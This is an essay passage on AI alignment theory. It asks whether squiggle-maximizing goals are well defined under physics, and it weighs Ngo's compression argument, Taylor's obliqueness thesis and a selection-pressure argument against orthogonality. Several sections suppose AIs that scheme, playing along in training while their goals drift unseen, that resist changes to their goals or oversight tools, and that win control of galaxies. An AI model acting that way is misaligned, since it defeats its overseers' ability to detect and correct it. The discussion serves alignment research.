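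An endless future causes similar problems. If the agent cares about the final number of squiggles and can always increase it by preparing for another year, it may prepare forever and never make any. An agent that scores one point per squiggle per year would eventually start building, but its total score would also be infinite if even one squiggle could last forever.

### Squiggles inside computers

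Two agents that agree about every molecule in a laboratory might still disagree about whether a simulated squiggle counts. One might require real atoms, while the other might accept anything with the right structure, including a pattern of bonds in a computer's memory.

Simulating a squiggle takes more material than making one, so accepting simulations as squiggles seems at first to make little difference. Recording the positions of 1,000 atoms takes 30,000 bits, with three coordinates per atom and ten bits per coordinate. Even if a computer could store one bit in each atom, the record would take thirty times as many atoms as the molecule.

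But programmers usually store identical things as one description and a count of the copies. A 1,000-bit counter can hold any number up to about $10^{301}$, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. If a description and a counter were enough to satisfy the agent's goal, it would hardly need factories, and would fill the galaxy with memory for one extremely long number. It could add simulated years in the same way, since a squiggle that never changes takes no work to simulate.

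Most people would say that a number in a counter isn't a collection of molecules. The agent might agree, but then its goal must specify how detailed a simulation has to be, such as whether the computer must store each copy separately or update it at every step. Making real molecules might again take the fewest resources under a stricter rule, but not under a slightly looser one.

The agent might also suspect that its world is a simulation. If it accepts simulated squiggles, it will carry on as before. If it insists on atoms in the outermost reality, it will turn its attention to the world outside the simulation, like AIXI-atomic.

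### Approximate objects and extreme cases

The best defence of the pattern goal is that better physics nearly always keeps molecules as very accurate approximate objects. *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules* (Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault, 2024) gives this defence a firm basis. Lombardi and colleagues had objected that holding nuclei still gives them an exact position and zero momentum, which the uncertainty principle forbids. Huggett and colleagues reply that the Born–Oppenheimer approximation needs only nuclei that stay close to one arrangement, in an ordinary quantum state, with much less energy of motion than the electrons. That describes a stable molecule well, so conclusions drawn from the approximation still hold without its simplifications. Lombardi and colleagues, who have never questioned that the approximation works, answer that their main worry was always the symmetry of the full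 equation.

Experiments support the defence too. Condensed Concepts' *The emergence of molecular structure from quantum theory* (2026), a post on a physics blog, notes that scientists routinely measure where nuclei are likely to be by scattering X-rays or neutrons off them. The nuclei jitter even at the lowest temperatures, but over distances much smaller than the gaps between them. A styrene molecule would have to break and remake bonds to become cubane, and Franklin and Seifert note that this is so unlikely to happen by quantum tunnelling that the molecule remains styrene indefinitely. There are exceptions, such as ammonia, whose nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 24 billion times a second. But for almost any molecule in a bottle, the question "is this ethanol?" has a clear answer that discoveries about quantum mechanics are unlikely to change.

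This is a good defence for a chemist, who deals with molecules more or less as they are found. A maximizer will deliberately make unusual things, because it looks for whatever counts as a squiggle and takes the fewest resources to make, which is also why it makes its squiggles small. Suppose two definitions of a squiggle differ on only one in a trillion of the objects that exist today. If the disputed kind of object takes far fewer resources to make, an agent using the looser definition will make almost nothing else, however rare that kind was before.

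A vague threshold is enough to cause this. Suppose an agent counts a squiggle as present in a place if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of finding it there. For an ordinary molecule, this gives the same answer as adding up the chances, because the molecule is almost certainly in one place. But experimenters have put molecules of about 2,000 atoms into superpositions of different positions. If the agent could spread one squiggle evenly over 100 places, the threshold rule would give it 100 points, while the chances would add up to

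$$100 \times 0.01 = 1.$$

An agent with the threshold rule would build equipment to spread molecules out if that took fewer resources than making another 99 of them, while an agent that added up the chances would leave its molecules where they were.

Not every vague boundary matters this much. Whether heavier isotopes of carbon count hardly matters to a diamond maximizer, because they are no easier to obtain than ordinary carbon. The reply from extreme cases works only if the disputed object is easy to make or scores many times over. Spread-out molecules might well meet neither condition, given how much apparatus they need. Coin tosses and counters are a much more serious problem because their scores grow exponentially, so even a machine that took a lot of resources to build would soon add more to the score than those resources could have added otherwise.

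### No meaning, or several?

In Tegmark's example, an AI's goal of getting souls into heaven became meaningless once the AI learned that there were no souls, because nothing it could do would count as success. De Blanc's method for translating a goal into a new model of the world wouldn't help much there, since nothing in the new model corresponds to souls.

In known physics, "as many squiggles as possible" could mean several things, most of them clear enough to act on. These readings give the same answers about everything in a chemistry laboratory but different answers about coin-tossing machines and computer memory. Two of the readings fail. The number of quantum branches has no value until somebody stipulates how finely to divide them, which makes that reading close to meaningless. The total number of squiggles in an infinite universe is infinite under every plan, so it can't guide a choice.

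Tegmark's guarantee is therefore too strong for a goal about particle arrangements, even without new physics. A goal can refer only to atoms and bonds and still leave open whether to count by weight, how far away to look and whether simulations count. Physics can rule out some answers, such as counting branches, but it doesn't determine which of the rest to use. A trained AI's answers would depend on how its concept of a squiggle happened to generalize. Two AIs could agree about every molecule chemists have made, yet one could fill its galaxy with molecules and the other with memory chips holding simulated ones.

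## Does growing intelligence push goals toward tiny patterns or away from them?

An AI that comes to want kinked molecules while it is weak may think very differently by the time it can build factories for them. Whether it still wants them then depends on how growing intelligence affects goals, and people who have studied the question disagree even about the direction. Some expect goals to become more like squiggles. Others expect goals to stay the same, drift unpredictably, or turn into a desire for more intelligence.

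### Compression

In 2024, Richard Ngo published the most detailed argument that intelligence leads to squiggles, trying to put Yudkowsky's ideas into his own terms. He said he wasn't endorsing the argument, and he soon followed it with a set of objections.

The argument begins with the idea that intelligence is largely a matter of finding patterns. Somebody who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can remember "cat", plus any details that don't fit, and forget the pixels. Marcus Hutter, the designer of AIXI, created a prize for compressing text based on this idea, and Ngo thinks the success of systems that learn by predicting their data has vindicated him. If the idea is right, a superintelligence will be under strong pressure to represent things compactly. Ngo assumes this pressure also applies to its goal, since it has to represent that too.

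He then asks which goals have the shortest descriptions, and suggests those that add up many separate parts:

$$U = \sum_r u(x_r),$$

where $x_r$ is whatever is in the small region $r$, and $u$ is one scoring rule that applies everywhere. The description needs only $u$, however many regions there are. A goal that also depends on how the regions fit together may need much more, since 1,000 regions make 499,500 pairs. Ngo expects short goals to have a wide scope, too. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" sounds more modest than "as many as possible anywhere", but an agent with the modest goal needs to know what a room is, and whether the doorway and the air ducts belong to it. A boundary taken from physics, such as the region that light from here can ever reach, is easier to state. So the simplest goals roughly resemble squiggle maximization. (Ngo's earlier version had no boundary at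 all, but Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate some standard requirements of rationality.)

Training might seem to prevent the drift, because an AI that acted on a squiggle goal would lose reward. But a schemer doesn't act on its goal during training. Suppose that training minimizes

$$L + \lambda K,$$

where $L$ is how badly the AI performs, $K$ is the length of its goal in bits, and $\lambda$ is how strongly training favours short descriptions. Training will replace the goal with one that is $\Delta K$ bits shorter if

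$$\lambda\,\Delta K > \Delta L,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the resulting loss of performance. If the goal guides what the AI does in training, $\Delta L$ may be large. For a schemer it is about zero, since the AI plays along whatever it wants, and so nothing stands in the way of a shorter goal. Ngo imagines AIs that start out aligned and become steadily more misaligned in this way, without any change in their behaviour.

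The pressure would be very weak, though. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so deleting an 8,000-bit goal altogether would shorten it by one part in two billion. Weak pressure can still determine the outcome if nothing opposes it, but ordinary randomness in training could easily be stronger.

### The hedonists' example

Ngo compares the process to people trying to make their moral views systematic. Utilitarians want to maximize welfare but disagree about what it is. Some define it with a list of good things, such as knowledge and friendship, which stays close to what most people value but is long. Others define it as the satisfaction of preferences, which is shorter but treats a pointless preference like any other and still requires a definition of "preference". Hedonists count only pleasure. A hedonist who would fill the universe with hedonium already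 has something like a squiggle goal, where the squiggle is whatever tiny circuit produces pleasure best.

Ngo says that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, and he calls this somewhat worrying evidence. He gives no figures, and plenty of very clever philosophers have studied the view closely and rejected it. A commenter pointed out that people who call themselves hedonists may still listen to complicated music and raise families. Ngo agreed that most of them aren't fully committed, but he found it striking that they care about hedonium at all.

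The comparison shows that intelligent people can talk themselves into a goal about tiny patterns. But the hedonists' pattern wasn't arbitrary, because they already valued pleasure and promoted it above the other things they valued. An AI that simplified its goals this way would presumably also promote something it already cared about, so an AI that had learned to please graders might end up wanting the smallest possible device that awards full marks. People would find the result just as worthless as kinked molecules, but they could have guessed it from the AI's training.

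### Is the shortest goal a squiggle?

The shortest utility function gives every outcome the same number, so an agent that has it wants nothing. Training would presumably stop compression before that point, since an AI that wants nothing has no reason to cooperate. But it isn't obvious that compression would stop at squiggles either. A list of the positions of 1,000 atoms takes 30,000 bits, nearly four times the length of Yudkowsky's imagined specification of worthwhile happiness, so an arbitrary squiggle of that size is a complicated goal. A small molecule is much simpler, at least for an agent that knows chemistry. Chemists can write ethanol as "CCO", which takes 24 bits at eight bits per letter. So compression might favour some squiggles, but it would work against an elaborate squiggle as much as against human values.

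A commenter on Ngo's post raised a further difficulty, which is that "compressed" can mean two things. Let $f$ be the part of a mind that turns observations into concepts, and $U$ the part that scores the concepts, so that the whole goal is

$$U \circ f.$$

In Ngo's first step, compression means that $f$ turns a large input, such as a photograph, into a short output, such as "dog". A function that can do this for any photograph may itself be very complicated. The simplicity in his second step is a property of $U \circ f$ as a whole, and $f$ doesn't become simpler just because its output is short.

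Ngo replied that the concept of a dog should include the concepts of fur, noses and barking, because an agent needs them to use it. The commenter wasn't convinced, since knowing that something is a dog is often enough to predict that it will bark. I think this objection weakens Ngo's argument more than either of them said, because an agent that already has $f$ can state many goals very briefly.

A simple goal can easily be about large and complicated things if the agent has good high-level concepts. "More dogs" and "more happy people" are both short goals for an agent that has a single concept for dogs and another for happy people.

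Ngo's first objection to his own argument is about speed. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model, the basic theory of particles, but an agent that stored only the Standard Model would take far too long to work out anything about chemistry. Intelligent minds therefore keep the detailed facts as well as the theory. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers what she knows about the park's animals, and she uses the theory to organize those facts and predict how an unfamiliar animal will behave. Ngo therefore weakens his first step to say that growing intelligence makes representations more *systematic*, meaning that the agent could derive more of them from a few basic ones, without making the total any smaller.

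He also considers whether the pressure might affect beliefs more than goals, since beliefs have to match the world and goals don't. He is sceptical of this, partly because the line between the two is blurry, as wanting something is rather like believing that it would be good. He points out that an agent pursuing a goal very hard will keep running into borderline cases. If it decides each one arbitrarily, its goal gets longer and longer, so it has a reason to look for a general principle. Moral philosophers face the same choice when their theory implies something strange in a thought experiment, and they either add an exception or accept the conclusion. This argument fits an agent that writes its rules down, but a neural network can score any borderline case without storing anything new, so it may never need a general principle.

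The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that an AI generally doesn't want its goals to change, and could accept being somewhat less intelligent to keep them. People will also try to stop the drift, using adversarial training and tools for inspecting networks. Their efforts might fail against a superintelligence, but the AI's own resistance doesn't weaken as it becomes more capable. Ngo notes that this objection counts mainly against squiggles and much less against other bad goals. It also works only if the AI recognizes that its goals are changing. A hedonist, for example, usually doesn't feel that he has lost his old values, because he thinks pleasure always made them valuable.

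### Even numbers and the edge of the Earth

A LessWrong commenter called sunwillrise accepted most of Ngo's argument but denied that it leads to squiggles. In one of sunwillrise's examples, a simple AI has to pick a number from 1 to 10 and is satisfied with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The AI then becomes more intelligent, learns what an even number is, and restates its goal as "pick an even number". The new description is shorter because the AI has a better language, but the AI still accepts the same five numbers. On this view, a smarter AI describes all of its goals more briefly but doesn't seek out the goal with the shortest description.

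Ngo answered with the example of wanting to reach the edge of the Earth, a goal that made sense to someone who thought the Earth was flat. To keep that goal today, a person would have to imagine a world where the laws of physics are wrong and every photograph from space is fake, so the translated goal would be longer than the original. Ngo thinks it is more natural to adopt a similar goal that is simple in modern terms, such as going into space, reaching the poles or exploring new frontiers. Several old goals might then become the same new one, so nobody could recover the originals by translating back.

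He thinks the same thing happens in a milder form to goals that still make sense. People once thought air was a basic substance, but it is a mixture of about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 0.93 per cent argon. Somebody who wants air therefore has to decide whether a mixture with slightly different proportions still counts, or one with the same proportions at a much higher pressure. It might be simpler to want gas, though "gas" may later turn out to be a messy concept too.

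Ngo seems right about the edge of the Earth. The old goal was about something that doesn't exist, so its owner has to revise it or give it up. But the air example seems to favor sunwillrise. An agent considering replacing "air" with "gas" in its goal could foresee that it might end up filling a room with chlorine, which would be a failure by its current goal. Storing the three percentages, with some limits on how far they can vary, would take perhaps a hundred bits, and a superintelligence is unlikely to abandon its goal to save so little space.

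In the numbers example, the list and the description "even" agreed only because the AI had so few options. If somebody offers it the numbers from 1 to 1,000, five of them are on the list, while 500 are even. A superintelligence will have many new options. As sunwillrise says, the agent has a strong reason to keep any answer its old goal already gives. But where the old goal gives none, the agent has to extend it somehow, and a preference for short descriptions could then affect the result.

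Better physics would still include kinked molecules, just as it still includes air but not an edge of the Earth. An AI that already wanted such molecules would therefore probably go on wanting them. But Ngo's argument is supposed to explain how an AI that wanted something else would come to want squiggles. Most of the things an AI might learn to care about, such as people or working software, will also still exist in any better theory.

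Another commenter doubted that the overall trend is towards simplicity. A dog's goals are more complex than those of a single-celled organism, and a person's are more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. Each idea may get shorter as minds improve, but the number of ideas grows. Sunwillrise reported that every gain in wisdom since childhood had made moral questions look more complicated. The comparisons between species are suggestive, but evolution gave dogs and people their drives separately, so they are weak evidence of what happens when one agent becomes smarter.

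### Obliqueness

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thinks that intelligence changes goals but doesn't lead them all to one place. Her 2024 *obliqueness thesis* rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence grows. She compares anyone who wants to influence the far future to someone steering a boat in a current, who can't ignore the current but doesn't have to go wherever it leads.

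One of her arguments concerns the form of an agent's preferences. A weak agent in a complicated world can't compute the expected utility of every plan, so it won't have anything like a neat utility function. A very intelligent agent has a reason to acquire one, because if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, others could charge it a small fee for each swap and take its money indefinitely. The kind of preferences an agent has is therefore correlated with its intelligence. This seems correct, and it suggests that an AI could become a true squiggle *maximizer* only at a fairly high level of intelligence. But the argument doesn't limit what an agent with consistent preferences could want, whether kinked molecules, coral reefs or anything else.

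Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose one agent thinks that a coin is equally likely to land either way, and values a plan at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U_{\text{heads}} + \tfrac{1}{2}U_{\text{tails}}.$$

A second agent thinks heads has a probability of two thirds, but cares half as much about what happens if the coin lands heads. It values the same plan at

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}U_{\text{heads}} + \tfrac{1}{3}U_{\text{tails}} = \tfrac{1}{3}U_{\text{heads}} + \tfrac{1}{3}U_{\text{tails}}.$$

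That is two thirds of the first agent's figure for every plan, so the two agents always choose alike, and nobody could tell from their choices which has the odd belief and which has the odd values. Beliefs clearly change with intelligence, so Taylor doubts that values could be wholly independent of intelligence, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. Somebody could reply that the agents would start choosing differently after seeing the coin tossed a few hundred times, because the evidence would change only their beliefs.

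Taylor anticipates the reply and offers *logical induction*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. When a statement can be neither proved nor refuted, its probability can settle almost anywhere, as a value can, but it also shifts in an orderly way as the market makes the probabilities consistent with one another, as a belief does. She suspects that much of what people call values is like this. If so, no part of the mind holds a goal that stays unchanged while the rest improves.

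Her argument from ontological change bears most directly on squiggles. She argues that agents usually state their goals in terms of their ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to have different ontologies, so goals and intelligence are correlated. She finds the known methods for translating a goal from one ontology to another, including de Blanc's, unsatisfying. She says paperclips seem most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence and become less natural to think about as intelligence increases. A mouse has no concept of a paperclip, and a superintelligence might find the concept meaningless.

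This objection works better against paperclips than against squiggles. A superintelligence will need to reason about molecules to design nearly anything, so a kinked molecule can't seem unnatural to it in the way a paperclip might. If anything, the objection applies better to less intelligent agents, because an agent has to be fairly intelligent before it can want a particular arrangement of atoms at all.

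Taylor's reasoning does apply to the choice of squiggle. Chemistry doesn't single out one particular kink, even though it may be a natural way to describe the world. Taylor points out that some values are easier to represent because they reuse ideas the mind already needs for other purposes. A mind that regularly uses the idea of a crystal could represent a liking for crystals with little extra information, while a liking for one odd kink would require a separate description of that kink. An oblique drift might therefore move the AI's goal from the kink to some more regular pattern, but this would make no difference to whether people survive.

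Taylor also notes that people who have thought longer about certain questions are more likely to accept some counterintuitive views, such as that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious. She takes this as a sign that thinking makes values more symmetrical. But people who already find such views attractive may be more likely to spend years thinking about them. She guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is almost diagonal, about 3 degrees off, though she admits it's unclear what the number would mean.

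### Selection for intelligence

In April 2026, a writer who goes by lumpenspace took a stronger position in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land. Lumpenspace grants that intelligence doesn't produce human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but denies that an AI that keeps improving itself would keep a crude goal left over from training. Lumpenspace argues that where agents compete, those that value intelligence for its own sake will beat those that use it only as a means, so goals end up at "intelligence optimization itself" rather than at human values or paperclips.

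The argument depends on a crude goal putting an AI at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximizer has to keep "paperclip" meaningful whenever its understanding of physics changes, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident, and refuse self-improvements that would weaken the goal. It has to do this while holding off rivals that don't have these constraints. Lumpenspace concedes that an AI could manage all this, but expects it to lose to rivals in a ruthless competition.

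Even a small cost could matter if growth compounds. Suppose two AIs each start with a tonne of machinery, and the faster one doubles until it has a mass equal to all the ordinary matter in our galaxy, about $10^{44}$ grams. That takes 126 doublings. If the squiggle maximizer's growth rate is lower by a fraction $\varepsilon$, its rival ends up larger by a factor of

$$2^{126\,\varepsilon}.$$

At 1 per cent the rival is 2.4 times as large, and at 5 per cent about 80 times. (The real gap would be smaller, because an AI that can spread only at a limited speed soon runs short of nearby matter and stops doubling.)

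But it's hard to see why the goal should put a squiggle maximizer at even a 1 per cent disadvantage. It could store a description of its molecule, spend the whole competition building computers and probes, and start making the molecules after it had won. Until then it would do what an intelligence maximizer does. Lumpenspace acknowledges this reply but says it doesn't settle whether such motives would survive long reflection. That may be true, but it is a separate argument about whether the goal is stable.

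Lumpenspace uses humans as evidence about whether goals stay stable. Evolution gave people an urge to see what was in the next valley, and they ended up mapping the cosmic microwave background. On this view, general intelligence broadens narrow drives. But people, including the physicists who built the Large Hadron Collider, also kept their old drives, such as hunger. One commenter predicted that Yudkowsky would say an AI will notice that its goal is an accident of training and not care, much as people know that evolution produced their love for their children and love them no less. Another noted that physics students don't lose their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics. Somebody replied that losing one's belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal, so it seems to matter which part of the ontology changes.

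Taylor described how the goal could lose its influence without the AI ever deciding to drop it. A mind might have one component that scores possible futures by a simple rule, and others that plan, model and reason. If the scoring component stays crude while the others become more sophisticated, the others might develop drives of their own and learn to work around it, as people use contraception to work around evolution. This could happen in some designs, but a capable AI that cared about its squiggles would have strong reason to watch for it.

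An AI that wants intelligence could also end up making tiny patterns, the outcome this goal was supposed to avoid. It would need some idea of what counts as more intelligence, and one commenter pointed out that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endlessly many directions in mathematics. If the AI used a fixed test, it might do best by filling space with the smallest device that could pass, and those devices would be squiggles. Lumpenspace could answer that competition favors whatever works, regardless of test scores, but then it would favor intelligence only as long as the advantage from intelligence outweighs the resources it uses.

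Selection may stop favoring greater intelligence fairly early. One commenter observed that thinking uses energy that an agent could use to spread, so selection works against any unnecessary intelligence. Once technology has reached its limits, the winners might be "locusts", self-copying probes with just enough intelligence to consume whatever they reach. Others replied that intelligence has repeatedly opened new sources of energy, and that a locust with poor military strategy could lose to a cleverer opponent. They are right about history so far, but the commenter was talking about a time when there is nothing left to discover. A locust that fills the galaxy with copies of itself would look a lot like a squiggle maximizer whose squiggle is a locust, although it would reach that outcome through selection and needn't want anything.

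### Winning early

Lumpenspace treats lock-in as the strongest objection. An AI with a crude goal only has to beat its rivals once and then prevent new ones from appearing. Lumpenspace replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, manage its expansion, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee, all of which take intelligence. Rome and the British Empire each dominated their surroundings for a time, and competition among their parts resumed when they weakened.

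Both empires were made up of people with aims of their own, whereas an AI could be made up of copies that share one goal. It could also guard against copying errors. Suppose it stores 101 copies of its goal, each bit in each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping, and it reads each bit by majority vote. The chance of reading a given bit wrongly is then about $10^{-73}$. This protects the wording of the goal but not the AI's interpretation of it, so changes in ontology remain a problem. The winner may well need a great deal of intelligence to stay safe, but that would not give it a reason to value intelligence for its own sake. It could use a tenth of a galaxy for defence and turn the rest into the molecular pattern it values.

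The selection argument is strongest when many AIs compete for a long time and none gets far ahead. Lumpenspace's essay lists results that would count against the argument, such as capable models that preserve their literal training targets through major changes of ontology. The maze agents that still valued features of their first object after training on a second are slight evidence that accidental preferences can persist, though those agents had almost no ontology.

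People also select among AIs, and not only for intelligence. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that if AI improves slowly, doesn't deceive anyone, and people delete each system that misbehaves, the result will be evolutionary pressure towards friendliness. This argument depends mostly on the condition about deception, because deleting the systems that misbehave openly would leave any deceptive ones in place.

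### Goals about computation

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Ngo's argument, gave a different reason to doubt squiggles. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats itself as an abstract algorithm and chooses as if it were deciding what that algorithm does wherever it runs. Nesov proposed extending this idea from choices to goals. An agent might care about how other algorithms behave, or about the properties of mathematical structures, and care about physical objects only as a means of computing. It would then fill space with *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as much as possible, and would care about a molecule's shape only if that shape made a better computer.

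The prediction follows if the AI has goals of that kind, but the decision theory doesn't give it those goals. An agent can think of itself as an algorithm, coordinate with every copy of itself, and still want kinked molecules. The coordination would probably help it make more of them. Nesov's idea fits better with an AI that was trained only on symbols, such as proofs and programs, and never learned to treat physical objects as special. From a distance, the outcome might still look like squiggles, with one small processor repeated across a galaxy. Whether it would be as worthless depends on what the processors were computing, because the computations could include minds.

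### What this means for the orthogonality thesis

These views are mostly compatible with the weak form of the thesis, which requires only that a suitable agent be possible. Ngo told sunwillrise that a strong tendency towards simple goals is consistent with the weak form. Lumpenspace accepts it outright. Taylor has some doubts, because an agent with very incoherent values may be unable to become highly intelligent, and some values may be incompatible with an accurate picture of the world.

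Another, simpler exception arises at low intelligence, where a mind's model of the world can be too simple to represent some goals. A bee, for example, can't want a molecule with a particular kink. In the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, one commenter declared the thesis refuted for this reason. The usual reply is that the strong form already allows for this, since the claim is only that there is no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal, and pursuing a goal includes understanding what it is about.

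If sunwillrise is right, the strong form holds, because a growing mind translates its goal and keeps pursuing it. If compression forces goals to become simple, then complicated goals such as human values are harder for a superintelligence to keep than simple ones. The strong form would then be false, but, as Christiano warned, that should not reassure anyone.

Taylor says the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false because some combinations of goals and intelligence are more natural than others. On a strict reading, that doesn't follow. A liking for crystals may be easier to specify if the mind already has the concept of a crystal, but nobody has shown that a goal about a molecular kink involves any difficulty beyond describing the kink. Her argument about ontology is stronger, since an agent that couldn't keep its goal when its understanding of physics changed would face a difficulty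 that the goal itself doesn't explain.

The selection argument depends heavily on how strictly one reads the word "strong". Several commenters objected that even the strong form concerns which minds somebody could design, not which would win a competition. A squiggle maximizer with 95 per cent of its rival's cognitive efficiency would pass Yudkowsky's proposed test. But if it also grew at a 5 per cent lower rate, it would be about 80 times smaller than its rival by the time the rival reached a galaxy's mass. The strong thesis could therefore be true even if squiggle maximizers lost nearly everything to competitors. They would still have a chance if one AI got so far ahead that no race took place.
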